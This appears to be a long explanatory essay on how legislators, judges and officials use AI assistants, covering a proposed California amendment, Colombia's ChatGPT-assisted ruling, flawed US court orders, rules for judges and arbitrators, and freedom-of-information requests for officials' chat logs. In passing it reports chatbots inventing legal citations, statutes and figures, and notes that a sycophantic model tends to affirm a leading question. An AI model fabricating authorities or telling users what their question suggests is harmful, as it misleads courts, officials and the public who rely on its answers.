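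Finally, the member asks an assistant which of 40 ideas for helping tenants she should introduce. She files its first choice, using the text it wrote, and both houses pass the bill without anyone reading it. The amendment is meant to prevent this, but members already vote on texts they haven't read. The Washington Examiner calls it an "age-old problem" that massive bills reach members of Congress only hours before a vote. If a landlords' association had written the same bill and nobody had read it, the law would stand. Krell could reply that a lobbyist is human, and she regards human experience as essential to good lawmaking. But tenants elected neither the lobbyist nor the assistant, and in both cases their representatives failed to do their job of reading the bill.

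A legislature also decides collectively, which makes "replaced" even harder to define. The California Assembly has 80 members, and an ordinary bill needs 41 votes. Suppose the lead bill passes 43 to 37, and three of the members in favour asked a chatbot how to vote and followed its answer. Without them the bill would have had 40 votes and failed. One could say that AI decided the outcome, that it decided three votes, or that it decided nothing because 43 people voted. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would determine that replacement had happened. The law professor Ryan Calo warned that such rules need to be precise about what is forbidden and to whom.

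### Proving that AI replaced a decision

The most likely challenger is someone the law harms, such as a landlord fined for failing to test. He would have to show that AI had replaced the legislators' judgment. The text would not help him much, because a bill that members debated and one they never read could have identical wording. A detector might show that AI wrote both, but Krell would allow that. To show what members read and thought about, he would need their chatbot conversations or testimony from them and their aides.

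American law makes that evidence hard to get. The federal constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned outside Congress about their speeches and debates, and most states have a similar clause. California's constitution has no such clause, but its courts also avoid asking legislators for their reasons. In 1975 the state's supreme court stopped litigants from questioning Los Angeles County supervisors about why they had adopted an ordinance. These protections keep prosecutors and wealthy opponents from using lawsuits to punish legislators for their votes. A legislator's chat with an AI assistant about whether to support a bill is close to the kind of deliberation they cover.

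Courts are also reluctant to examine how an enacted bill was passed. The US Supreme Court held in 1892 that when the presiding officers of both chambers have signed a bill, judges should accept that Congress passed it and not search the record for mistakes. California's courts follow a similar rule. These rules concern whether a bill passed, so they do not directly settle who made the decision. But they exist because people need to rely on published laws, and that reason applies here too.

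A clearly worded constitutional amendment could override these doctrines, but the consequences might be worse than the problem. The losing side in any important vote could demand its opponents' chatbot logs, and a law could remain in doubt for years while the courts examined them. Offices would be safer deleting their records, since careful records could become evidence against their own bills. A lobbyist could also have an AI assistant design a bill and give it to a member without saying so. And if the landlord won, the tenants would lose their lead tests because a legislator had been lazy.

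California already has a simpler rule against hasty lawmaking. Since 2016, its constitution has required the legislature to publish a bill in its final form at least 72 hours before the vote, except in emergencies. Anyone can check when a bill was published without having to establish what a legislator was thinking. The rule can't make members read the bill, but it gives opponents and journalists three days to find clauses included by mistake.

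Krell also hopes the amendment will get voters talking about the role of AI in society, and it might do that well. A declaration that people make the laws could do the same without a power to strike laws down.

### Leaving it to voters

There is a good case for no legal limit on how legislators use AI assistants to make up their minds. The law already lets them vote for almost any reason, even a bad one, and voters can remove them without meeting a court's standard of proof. An opponent can ask in a public debate what the exemption in the lead bill is for, and if the member doesn't know, it matters little whether Claude or a lobbyist wrote it.

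Strict limits would also burden some legislators more than others. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Legislators there have no full-time staff, so a ban would burden her far more than a member of Congress who can hand the same work to an aide. The worry that legislators will lose the skill to judge a bill is serious, but a court order can't restore that skill.

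Elections are a crude remedy, however, because a voter has one vote for a member's entire record, many seats are safe, and a bad law can do harm for years before the next election. Voters also can't punish something they don't know about. Chambers could allow members to use assistants but require them to disclose it. Without such a rule, people in Porto Alegre learned that an AI assistant had written their ordinance only because Rosário boasted about it on social media.

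## What may judges use AI for?

Courts generally let judges use AI to organise files, summarise documents and edit their writing, but not to decide cases. They disagree about the tasks in between, such as legal research, and about whether judges must tell the parties that they used AI. Judges face stricter limits than ministers or legislators because a judgment has to meet conditions that a policy or a vote does not.

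A judge must decide a case on what the parties submitted and argued. Suppose residents go to court to stop the closure of their rural hospital, and the two sides dispute how long an ambulance takes in winter. A judge who asked an AI assistant for another estimate would be collecting evidence that neither side had seen or could challenge, although a minister who asked for one would be doing her job. The model code behind most American states' rules of judicial conduct already forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, with or without AI.

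The judge must also give reasons that a higher court can review, and the ruling must come from the judge to whom the law assigned the case. Lawyers in many countries call the second requirement the right to a lawful or "natural" judge, and it stops governments from choosing a friendly judge for a particular dispute. Letting an AI assistant decide the case would violate this requirement, even if the assistant's answer were correct.

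### Colombia: the ruling that quoted ChatGPT

On 30 January 2023, the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla ruled on an autistic boy's medical costs with help from ChatGPT, according to La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*. The boy's mother could not afford the fees for his therapy or the travel to it. She had brought a *tutela*, a fast claim that protects constitutional rights, against the family's health insurer. A lower court had ruled for her, and Padilla upheld its decision.

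In his ruling, Padilla first cited the constitution and a 2016 precedent with very similar facts, and concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. He then said he would use AI to extend his arguments, and included four questions to ChatGPT with the answers. He wrote that he wanted to save drafting time, not to replace the judge, and that he had checked the information.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (August 2024). Its staff put Padilla's questions to the same version of ChatGPT, 3.5, more than a year after he had. One person repeated them exactly, another added that he was a Colombian labour judge, and a third claimed to be a law student. The table summarises the answers Padilla received and those the first two staff members received.

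| Question | Padilla's answer | Same question, repeated | Asked as a Colombian judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from therapy fees? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country | It may depend on the disability and the family's finances |
| Should courts grant *tutela* claims in these cases? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health | It depends on the country's law and the facts | Possibly, if the fees obstruct access to therapy |
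| Are the fees a barrier to care? | Yes, in some cases | (Staff forgot to ask) | They could be, if they are an excessive burden |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes | Courts in many countries have | Yes |

Each person asked only once, so chance or an update to ChatGPT could explain some of the differences. But ChatGPT's first answer to Padilla discussed Colombian law although the question he printed did not mention Colombia, so he may have given it context that he left out of the ruling. The court also thought he had only partly explained how he used the tool.

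His first answer was also wrong about the law. Law 1753 of 2015 is a national development plan, and the rules on these fees are elsewhere. Padilla had told the parties that he had checked the answers, so he either missed the error or did not check very carefully.

The court nevertheless found Padilla's ruling valid. Under its test, a judge violates the right to a lawful judge by using AI to replace human reasoning in interpreting the facts or evidence, giving reasons, or deciding. Such a ruling is invalid, however simple the case. False information from an assistant can also invalidate a ruling if it makes the reasons false. Padilla's ruling met the test because he had analysed the law and reached his conclusion before he used ChatGPT. He had protected the boy's privacy, but had not fully met the court's standards of transparency and responsibility.

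A judge less honest than Padilla could easily pass this test. The court relied on Padilla's sworn testimony and on the order of the sections in his ruling, but a judge could ask ChatGPT how to decide and then write a ruling that begins with the constitution. Padilla probably told the truth, and he had published far more than he needed to.

The court also said that a judge may ask a general-purpose assistant what autism is or which sources to consult, provided she treats the answer as risky and checks it, but may not ask it how to resolve the case. Padilla's second question, whether courts should grant such claims, comes very close to asking how to resolve the case.

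The court asked all judges to apply 12 principles, including transparency, verification and human control. It gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to publish guidance. The earlier rulings had covered the boy's transport only to therapy, and the court now required the insurer to cover other treatment too. Nobody blamed ChatGPT for the earlier mistake, which mattered more to his family than a wrong statute number.

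### Two American orders that should not have gone out

Padilla announced his use of AI, but two American federal judges had to explain theirs after lawyers found mistakes. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers told him that his opinion included quotations that were not in the decisions it cited and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. They also said it attributed quotations to their clients that the clients had never made. Grassley (2025) lists these problems in a letter to Neals. Neals withdrew the opinion. In August he issued a corrected one, in which he again refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

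On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a suit by a teachers' union and others against state officials. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case, MeriTalk reports. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for clarification.

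Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the policies of his chambers and the law school. The court had then released the opinion by mistake. Neals had explained his ban on AI to staff orally, and he now put it in writing.

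Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to pull together public information from the case file. Someone then filed an early draft that had skipped the usual checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently before Wingate sees it, and staff print all the cases it cites and attach them. (His letter gives the lawsuit two different case numbers, so it could have used a second reader too.)

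These measures would catch some of the errors more reliably than others. Printing the cited cases should expose an invented quotation from a precedent, which was part of Neals's problem, but not a declaration by someone who is not in the case. A second clerk might catch such a declaration, but only by comparing the draft with the case file as well as with the law.

In his order of 1 August, Wingate called the original mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, rather than errors in the core legal reasoning or the final judgment. This is too generous, because an order that relies on four declarations from outside the case has a problem with its evidence, which is more serious than a clerical error such as misspelling a witness's name. Under the Colombian court's approach, false information that a judge fails to notice can make the reasons for a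 decision false.

Neals's corrected opinion reached the same outcome, which suggests that AI did not decide that case. But the parties were entitled to true reasons the first time, and the defendants' lawyers had to do the checking the court had skipped. A litigant without a lawyer might have missed the mistakes.

Grassley also wanted the original orders restored to the public docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate refused to restore his because people might cite it as if it were valid, though a copy survives as an exhibit to a motion. Wingate could have restored the original with a notice on every page that it had no legal effect, so that people could see what went wrong without being misled.

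### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, consulted chatbots and wanted other judges to know. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, decided in May 2024, involved a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a child was injured, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim against him. The policy used the word "landscaping" in its ordinary sense, and the parties argued over whether the work qualified.

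Judge Newsom found that dictionaries did not settle the meaning of "landscaping," so he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT's answer was yes, and Google's chatbot broadly agreed. He described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, but suggested only that language models "might" inform the analysis (EDRM, *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*, 2024). Pillsbury's *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation* reports that the court decided the appeal based on Alabama law and the landscaper's insurance application, not the chatbots' answers.

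His main reason was that developers train models on enormous amounts of everyday writing, where one would look for ordinary meaning. Models can also take account of the words around a term, and they are cheap to use, unlike a survey of the public. A judge can publish the exact question for others to repeat, whereas a judge who chooses the most helpful of several dictionaries rarely has to mention the rest.

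Newsom acknowledged that models hallucinate, that their training data may neglect people who write little online, and that lawyers or judges could shop around for a convenient answer. He used models again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where the legal question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him without touching him. Newsom asked three models ten times each, and the answers varied in wording but mostly agreed in substance. He still thought it would be "myopic to ignore them", according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*.

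Repeating the question is a sensible way to check for chance variation, but it can't detect a bias that the models share. A chatbot's answer also doesn't measure how people use a word, because companies adjust their models after the initial training. Miller (2025) writes in *Extraordinary Meaning*, a law review article on the two concurrences, that a judge who finds the usual tools inconclusive may be tempted to ask a "synthetic super-genius."

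Newsom's wording may also have affected the answer. "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?" suggests a yes, and a sycophantic model is more likely to give one. The problem is worse in insurance cases, where courts usually read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so a judge needs to know whether the word has two reasonable meanings. A chatbot asked for *the* ordinary meaning is likely to give only one and make it sound settled.

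The parties also had no chance to test Newsom's method before he published it. With that chance, they could have asked the models about a swimming pool or a basketball court to see whether the answer depended on the example. His method is defensible as one check among several, but it would have been better to show the lawyers his questions before the hearing.

His case also shows a difficulty with the Colombian distinction between describing and deciding. If the appeal had depended on the meaning of "landscaping", the answer to a seemingly descriptive question would have largely decided who paid for the child's injuries.

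### What the rules allow

None of these judges had a detailed national rule on AI to follow at the time. American federal courts received interim guidance on 31 July 2025, just after the two faulty orders. *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, mentions the task force that prepared it. The table compares the interim guidance with four other sets of rules, using the October 2025 version for England and Wales.

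| | Permitted | Banned or discouraged | Confidentiality | Must the parties be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries, presentations, emails and other administrative work | Discourages legal analysis, and research that the judge can't verify | Only public information may go into a public chatbot; judges have a secure version of Copilot | Generally no |
| US federal courts | Use and experiments, with independent checking | Cautions against delegating decisions; urges extreme caution on new legal questions | Existing ethics rules apply; local courts can add their own | Not automatically; users should consider disclosure |
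| Colombia | Administrative work, legal searches and help with drafting | Weighing evidence, solving legal problems, or deciding only on the basis of an AI answer | No personal or confidential data in tools that keep, share or train on it | Yes, in detail |
| Kerala, India (district courts) | Approved tools, mainly for administrative work and translation, with human checking | Any use to reach findings, grant relief or write a judgment | Avoid cloud tools that the High Court has not approved | No general duty, but courts must keep a log |
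| European Union, AI Act | Tools that assist judges, subject to high-risk requirements | No ban on assistance; the final decision should remain human | Mostly left to data protection law and court rules | Yes, if the tool helps to decide about an individual, once the duties apply |

English judges remain personally responsible for everything they issue, but the guidance is advice rather than a statute. Kerala's High Court warns that judges and staff in its district courts may face discipline for breaking its July 2025 policy. The policy's ban on using AI to reach findings is unusually clear. A judge who asks AI which of two witnesses is more believable breaks it, even if she checks the answer. The policy doesn't cover the High Court's own judges, although they hear appeals from the courts it does cover.

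Colombia's rules are the most detailed, but also the hardest to reconcile with one another. The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) sorts permitted uses into administrative work, tasks that need careful review, and tasks that also need special transparency. The last group includes summaries of testimony, simulations of how a particular case might be decided, and help with the reasons for a decision. But under another article, judges are not to use AI to assess evidence, make value judgments or solve legal problems. Summarizing testimony almost always involves some assessment, because someone must choose what to leave out. In the judgment that ordered these rules, the Constitutional Court approved only summaries that did not interpret facts or evidence, so the council's rules seem looser than the judgment.

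In another respect they may be too strict. For anything beyond administrative work, judges must avoid a tool if they can't find out where its training data came from or how it works. Companies disclose so little about this that the rule, read literally, would exclude most commercial assistants. The council also tells judges to avoid free versions of commercial chatbots. In its July 2024 survey of court staff, about 30% of respondents used AI tools at work, mostly commercial and free ones, so many of these users would have had to change their habits.

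If something goes wrong, the council attributes the decision to the judge, whichever tool she used. In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, Losano (2026) asks whether the judge who signs or the program's creator should be responsible. The council's answer is the practical one for the parties, who can hardly appeal against a software company but can appeal a judge's ruling.

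The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems rather than judges' conduct. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Tools for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, do not count as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk tools will need to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Courts that use them will have to keep logs and assign trained people to oversee the tools.

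The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a court that buys such a tool does not have to meet them until then. It is uncertain how they will apply to a judge who asks an ordinary chatbot a legal question. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is intended for, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically to judges. But the Act treats anyone who gives a general system a new high-risk purpose as its supplier, with all of a supplier's duties. That could apply to a court that sets up ChatGPT as a tool for drafting judgments, though it seems odd to apply it to a judge who asks a single question.

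### California is stricter with arbitrators than with judges

California's SB 574 restricts arbitrators, who decide disputes privately. They are not judges, but parties who agree to arbitration often give up the right to go to court, and they can rarely appeal an award just because it was wrong. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 858 of the 2026 statutes, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the text. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws passed this year.

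An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. She also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as is practical, letting them comment on it. If the same rule had applied to Newsom, he would have had to show the parties his chatbot answers before relying on them.

The ban on delegation is less precise because the law doesn't define "decision-making process", which may or may not include summarizing 2,000 pages of evidence. The ban could also affect the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early version of the bill would keep that system out of arbitrations based in California. The final version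 is at least as broad on delegation, so it probably would too. However, the section on arbitrators sets no penalty, and a losing party would have to base any complaint on the existing grounds for cancelling an award.

From January, the law also requires lawyers to disclose to the court any use of generative AI in the documents they submit, and to personally verify every citation. It doesn't require judges to tell lawyers when they use AI in a ruling. It only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to review its standard on how judges use AI in deciding cases and revise it if necessary. A separate rule requires state courts to set AI policies for judges and staff, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*.

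Leaving judges to the Judicial Council is defensible because a legislature that tells judges how to reason may threaten their independence, and courts can correct mistakes through their own rules and higher courts. But Senator Chuck Grassley thinks the difference in treatment has gone too far at the federal level. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, published by his office, he praised a judge who makes lawyers disclose any use of AI, and urged judges to hold themselves to the standard they set for litigants.

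### Should the parties know?

The English guidance gives the main argument against a general duty to disclose AI use. Judges don't normally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They discuss cases with colleagues, try out arguments they later reject, and ask clerks for memos that the parties never see. This privacy lets a judge change her mind without defending every early thought. If an AI assistant only helps her prepare, one can argue that the parties should examine the reasons in her judgment rather than her notes.

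A duty to publish prompts could also lead to a second lawsuit about the first, just as California's proposed amendment might lead to lawsuits about laws. Padilla, like President Lee, drew scrutiny because he was open about using a chatbot.

But a clerk, unlike a commercial AI assistant, works for the court and can explain why she left a document out of a memo. Another problem, which the Colombian court stressed, is that people had learned of judges' AI use only when the judges declared it. If a judge doesn't declare it, a party can challenge a mistake that appears in the ruling but can't tell whether an AI summary omitted her best evidence.

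That is why the judge's written reasons are not always enough. Suppose the residents in the hospital case submit 40 statements about winter journeys, and an assistant's summary leaves out the three from ambulance drivers. The judge might then sincerely write that the evidence of delay was weak. The residents would probably think the judge had read the drivers' statements and found them unconvincing. If they knew about the summary, they could ask whether anyone had checked it against the originals.

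Colombia requires a judge whose AI use affects a decision to name the tool, model, company and date, and to explain how she used it. She must also provide her prompts and mark any text taken directly from the tool. These disclosures would help the residents, but they are a lot to ask of a judge who only had an assistant shorten a paragraph. Her prompts may also reveal doubts she resolved before deciding, which the privacy of preparatory work protects.

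If an AI assistant gives a judge a fact, precedent or definition that nobody argued about, the parties should hear of it before the ruling, as they will in California arbitrations. Otherwise they can respond only by appealing, which many people can't afford. The judge can put the new point to them without revealing what she thinks of it. She should do the same with a new point she finds in a library.

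When the assistant summarises evidence already in the file, a short statement in the judgment may be enough. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, said in a procedural decision that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries for accuracy, and had made the decision himself. The guidance for judges did not require him to disclose this. The parties had the same documents, so they could look for anything he had missed, and he did not have to publish any notes on how he decided.

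## Can the public obtain an official's chatbot conversations?

In Britain and many US states, the public can obtain an official's chatbot conversations if they concern official business and somebody has kept them. Requests have produced the chats of one British cabinet minister and of many city employees in Washington State. But freedom of information laws mostly do not cover presidents, members of Congress and judges while they hold office.

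### The legal test

Freedom of information laws vary, but the outcome of a request for a chat log usually depends on whether the conversation concerns official business, whether the public body (or someone else on its behalf) holds it, and whether an exemption applies.

Suppose a health minister asks an assistant about closing a rural hospital and then about a birthday present for her son. Only the question about the hospital is official business. Her department holds the hospital conversation if it is on a department system, and probably also if it is in her own account, because she is then keeping it on the department's behalf. The department must release it unless an exemption applies, such as the one for policy the government is still developing.

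In Britain, freedom of information law covers both the prompts staff enter for work and the answers they get, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law. If the tool keeps past conversations, the public body must search them. A chatbot's answer is not exempt just because it is wrong. Most of the guidance, which the ICO announced in May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, concerns the growing number of people who use AI to write their requests.

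American law is less settled. No court had published a decision on officials' chatbot conversations by September 2026, according to lawyer Steve Zansberg's article for the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The Texas Department of Transportation released its employees' chats in 2025. But the federal housing department (HUD) and the Department of Government Efficiency refused to release prompts and answers used in making policy. The city of Colorado Springs also refused to give a television station its mayor's chats.

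HUD and Colorado Springs both cited the protection for deliberation, which covers opinions and advice that officials exchange before a decision. It may not cover conversations with chatbots, because the federal exemption is for memos within or between agencies, and a commercial assistant belongs to no agency. Courts treat some outside consultants as staff, but in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to do so for Native American tribes that had written to the government about water they were claiming for themselves. A court might therefore ask whether an AI company has a stake in the subject of a conversation, as the company plainly would if an official asked ChatGPT how to regulate AI.

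In Britain, chat logs are easier to obtain than search histories. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, earlier requests for ministers' searches failed because a search, unlike a chatbot's answer, creates no new information. In Washington State, a court found in 2015 that even automatic logs of an agency's internet use were public records. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* argues that deliberately typed prompts must therefore be public records too.

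### Peter Kyle's seven questions

In January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for New Scientist, requested the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the history mixed personal and official conversations, and that converting one of the exported files into readable text and picking out the official parts would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

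The department suggested asking only for what Kyle had written as secretary of state, which it could copy from another file in the same export. It received that request the same day and released the conversations a month later, in March. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions:

- which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience
- which of those had the most listeners
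- why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI
- what digital inclusion means (asked twice, in slightly different words)
- how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background
- how to explain briefly what "quantum" is.

New Scientist's headline said that Kyle used ChatGPT "for policy advice", which fits at most one of these. When he asked why businesses were slow to adopt AI, ChatGPT gave ten reasons and then added solutions he had not asked for, including government grants, training and collaboration with technology companies. These are conventional ideas that any consultant might have suggested. Still, OpenAI would benefit if a government paid businesses to adopt AI, so it's useful for the public to know that OpenAI's product made the suggestion.

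The release doesn't include dates or the model version, and it doesn't show what Kyle did with the answers. The public also can't check how the department separated official questions from personal ones, and some questions, such as how to win an argument with the Treasury, could count as either.

Later requests produced much less. When somebody asked for the chats of all the department's ministers, DSIT replied that ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Another person asked for ministers' conversations through government email accounts between December 2024 and mid-March 2025, and DSIT's *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) records that the department held none. That answer is consistent with Kyle's release if he used a personal account or asked his questions earlier. A careful requester would therefore ask for official conversations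 in any account. The department also withheld its internal messages about the New Scientist story.

### Thousands of pages from Washington State

The Washington releases were far larger and showed much more about how a government uses an AI assistant. The public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Bellingham and Everett, which responded fastest and most fully.

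Most of the chats were mundane, but some were used to draft letters sent under a mayor's name. Bellingham Mayor Kim Lund wrote to the state in support of a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. Her assistant had asked ChatGPT to write the letter, and about half the sentences in Lund's version fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft. Zansberg overstates the overlap by describing that half as copied word for word. In Everett, a member of Mayor Cassie Franklin's administration entered three sentences into ChatGPT, which wrote an entire letter from Franklin urging a congressman to support a bill on police drones. Franklin couldn't remember whether anyone had told her that AI wrote it.

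*As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) describes a more troubling example. An Everett employee applying for $7 million in federal housing money had ChatGPT write more than 20 letters of support for local leaders and organisations to sign. The final application contained 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions. Because the letters differed from one another, a reader would probably take them for 23 separate judgments of the project. Still, the signers presumably agreed with their letters, and people often sign letters that an applicant has drafted.

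State guidelines call for AI-generated content to carry a label naming the model, the prompt and the person who reviewed it. None of the records the reporters examined included any disclosure. Everett's 2024 guidance also called for labels on some public material, but staff ignored it at least several times. A Bellingham resident who had complained about unploughed snow felt dismissed when she learned from the reporters that ChatGPT had written the city's reply, except for four words that an employee added.

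The logs also contain evidence in the cities' favour. ChatGPT's summary of 29 public comments on Everett's development plan described concern about rapid growth, but an employee read the comments and objected that most seemed to support more housing. Staff also caught a state law and airport figures that ChatGPT had made up. The published plan doesn't appear to contain factual errors. Without the chats, nobody outside the city could have known how often the assistant made mistakes or how often staff caught them.

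One set of logs suggested that a Bellingham employee had used ChatGPT to favour one vendor for a city contract, and the report led to an investigation, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*.

### How conversations go missing

The request to Bellingham and Everett returned no chats by elected officials, although Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor. She told Sanford that she had not been logged in, so the chats weren't saved, and said she now logs in. She considered the work "transitory", a category of records that agencies need not keep for long. An early draft of a proclamation may well be transitory, but nobody can check whether all her chats were.

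Some employees seem to have collected their own records. Several logs end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, probably because the records request had just arrived. An employee who exports their own chats can delete some of them first. Officials may also lose chats unintentionally if they use a temporary mode or if their office automatically deletes old data.

Everett's move to Microsoft Copilot should help, because a city that runs the tool can keep and search the logs itself. But when an assistant is built into office software, the record can be harder to recognise. An official who clicks a button to rewrite a paragraph may not think of this as a conversation. The document will contain the new paragraph, but the office's software settings determine whether the old one and the instruction are kept.

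The chatbot company may still have a copy of a conversation when the official doesn't. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. But freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, and usually cover a company only if it holds the information for one of them. That probably includes a company supplying a chatbot under a government contract, but not one that keeps data from a minister's personal account for its own purposes.

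The ICO says public bodies should move official chats into their ordinary records system and set a period for keeping them. This would also have made the first Kyle request easier to answer, because nobody would have had to separate his official questions from his private ones. British ministers must now use approved tools for official business, which should make such requests easier still to answer if ministers comply.

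### Presidents, legislators and judges

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the US president. His official records come under the Presidential Records Act, which House Democrats relied on when they asked Trump to preserve his chats. The public must wait until five years after a president leaves office to request these records. The president can extend that to as long as 12 years for some categories, including confidential advice between him and his advisers, but it is unclear whether a chatbot such as Grok counts as an adviser. If Trump's questions to Grok in December 2025 count as presidential records and still exist, the public could request them in January 2034, or in 2041 if he restricts them.

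On 1 April 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department, through its Office of Legal Counsel, issued an opinion calling the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. Historians and a transparency group sued five days later (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Historical Association v. Trump*). Judge John Bates found in May that the act is probably constitutional and that there was a "substantial risk" the White House was not complying (6abc, *Judge orders Trump administration to comply with Presidential Records Act*). American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, lists the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers among those his order covers, but not the president himself (*Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act*, 2026). Appeal judges sharply questioned the administration's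 position in October (Hallas, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026), but that hearing did not settle the case.

Even if the act survives, it is poorly suited to chatbots. A president who sends official messages from a private account must copy them to an official account within 20 days. But the act defines these messages as communications between individuals, which arguably excludes a conversation with Grok. The general duty to preserve records would still apply, but without a deadline.

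Chats are harder to obtain from members of Congress than from the president, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress and, by long custom, members own their office papers. A retiring member can delete every chat or donate them to a university. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the House of Commons as an institution but not individual MPs. By contrast, Washington State's supreme court held in 2019 that the state's public records law covers state legislators' offices.

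Sweden has one of the world's oldest rights to read official documents, but it is unclear whether anyone has requested Prime Minister Kristersson's prompts. A document is generally official if a public authority holds it and either received it from outside or completed it. Drafts and notes normally don't count unless the authority archives them. Kristersson's prompts look like notes, but ChatGPT's answers came from outside and might count as received. If the conversations are in his personal account, the government could also argue that it doesn't hold them.

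The U.S. Freedom of Information Act does not cover federal judges, and the confidentiality of their preparatory work would protect most of their chatbot conversations anyway.

### Whether officials need privacy to think

A technology secretary who doesn't understand antimatter should ask, and publishing the question mainly helps his opponents mock him. Publication can also do damage. A minister might ask what would happen if she closed every hospital with fewer than 50 beds, read the answer and drop the idea. If the question became public that week, people in dozens of towns would think they were about to lose their hospital. Officials who expect publication may stop asking such questions or log out before asking them. Publication can embarrass junior staff too. One Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for help because the city would not fund climate action. Publishing that request could be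 awkward for the employee and tells the public little.

This argument supports protecting prompts more than answers. The law protects internal advice partly so that advisers will speak frankly, but the prospect of publication won't make an assistant's advice less frank. An answer means little without its prompt, however. When Lee Jae Myung published Gemini's answer in South Korea, readers still needed his exact question to judge whether it was leading. Releasing answers alone would therefore protect officials but could mislead the public.

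The argument for releasing chats is that they can reveal an influence that leaves no other trace. No published document would have shown that ChatGPT wrote Franklin's drone letter or that someone may have steered a contract. A chat log is more like an email than the unrecorded corridor conversations that opponents of release usually compare it to, because it is written down and a company outside the government already has a copy. The law has long treated officials' emails as records, even though they are often as candid as corridor conversations.

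There is little evidence on whether releasing chats discourages officials from using assistants or keeping records. Lund says she now logs in, which suggests the opposite effect, but she was answering a reporter who had just asked about her missing chats.

### Delayed release and confidential inspection

Delaying release protects officials' unfinished thinking without hiding it permanently. American Oversight (2026) points out that records from Trump's first term could be eligible for release now. Historians will value them, but they became eligible too late for voters to use them in the 2024 election to judge that term. A city could choose a much shorter delay, such as a year after the decision. It could release routine drafting at once, since a letter no longer needs privacy after it has been sent.

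An independent auditor could also read the logs in confidence and report the kinds of use she found without publishing anyone's questions. The ICO can already read documents that a department has withheld when someone appeals a refusal, and American judges can examine disputed records in private.

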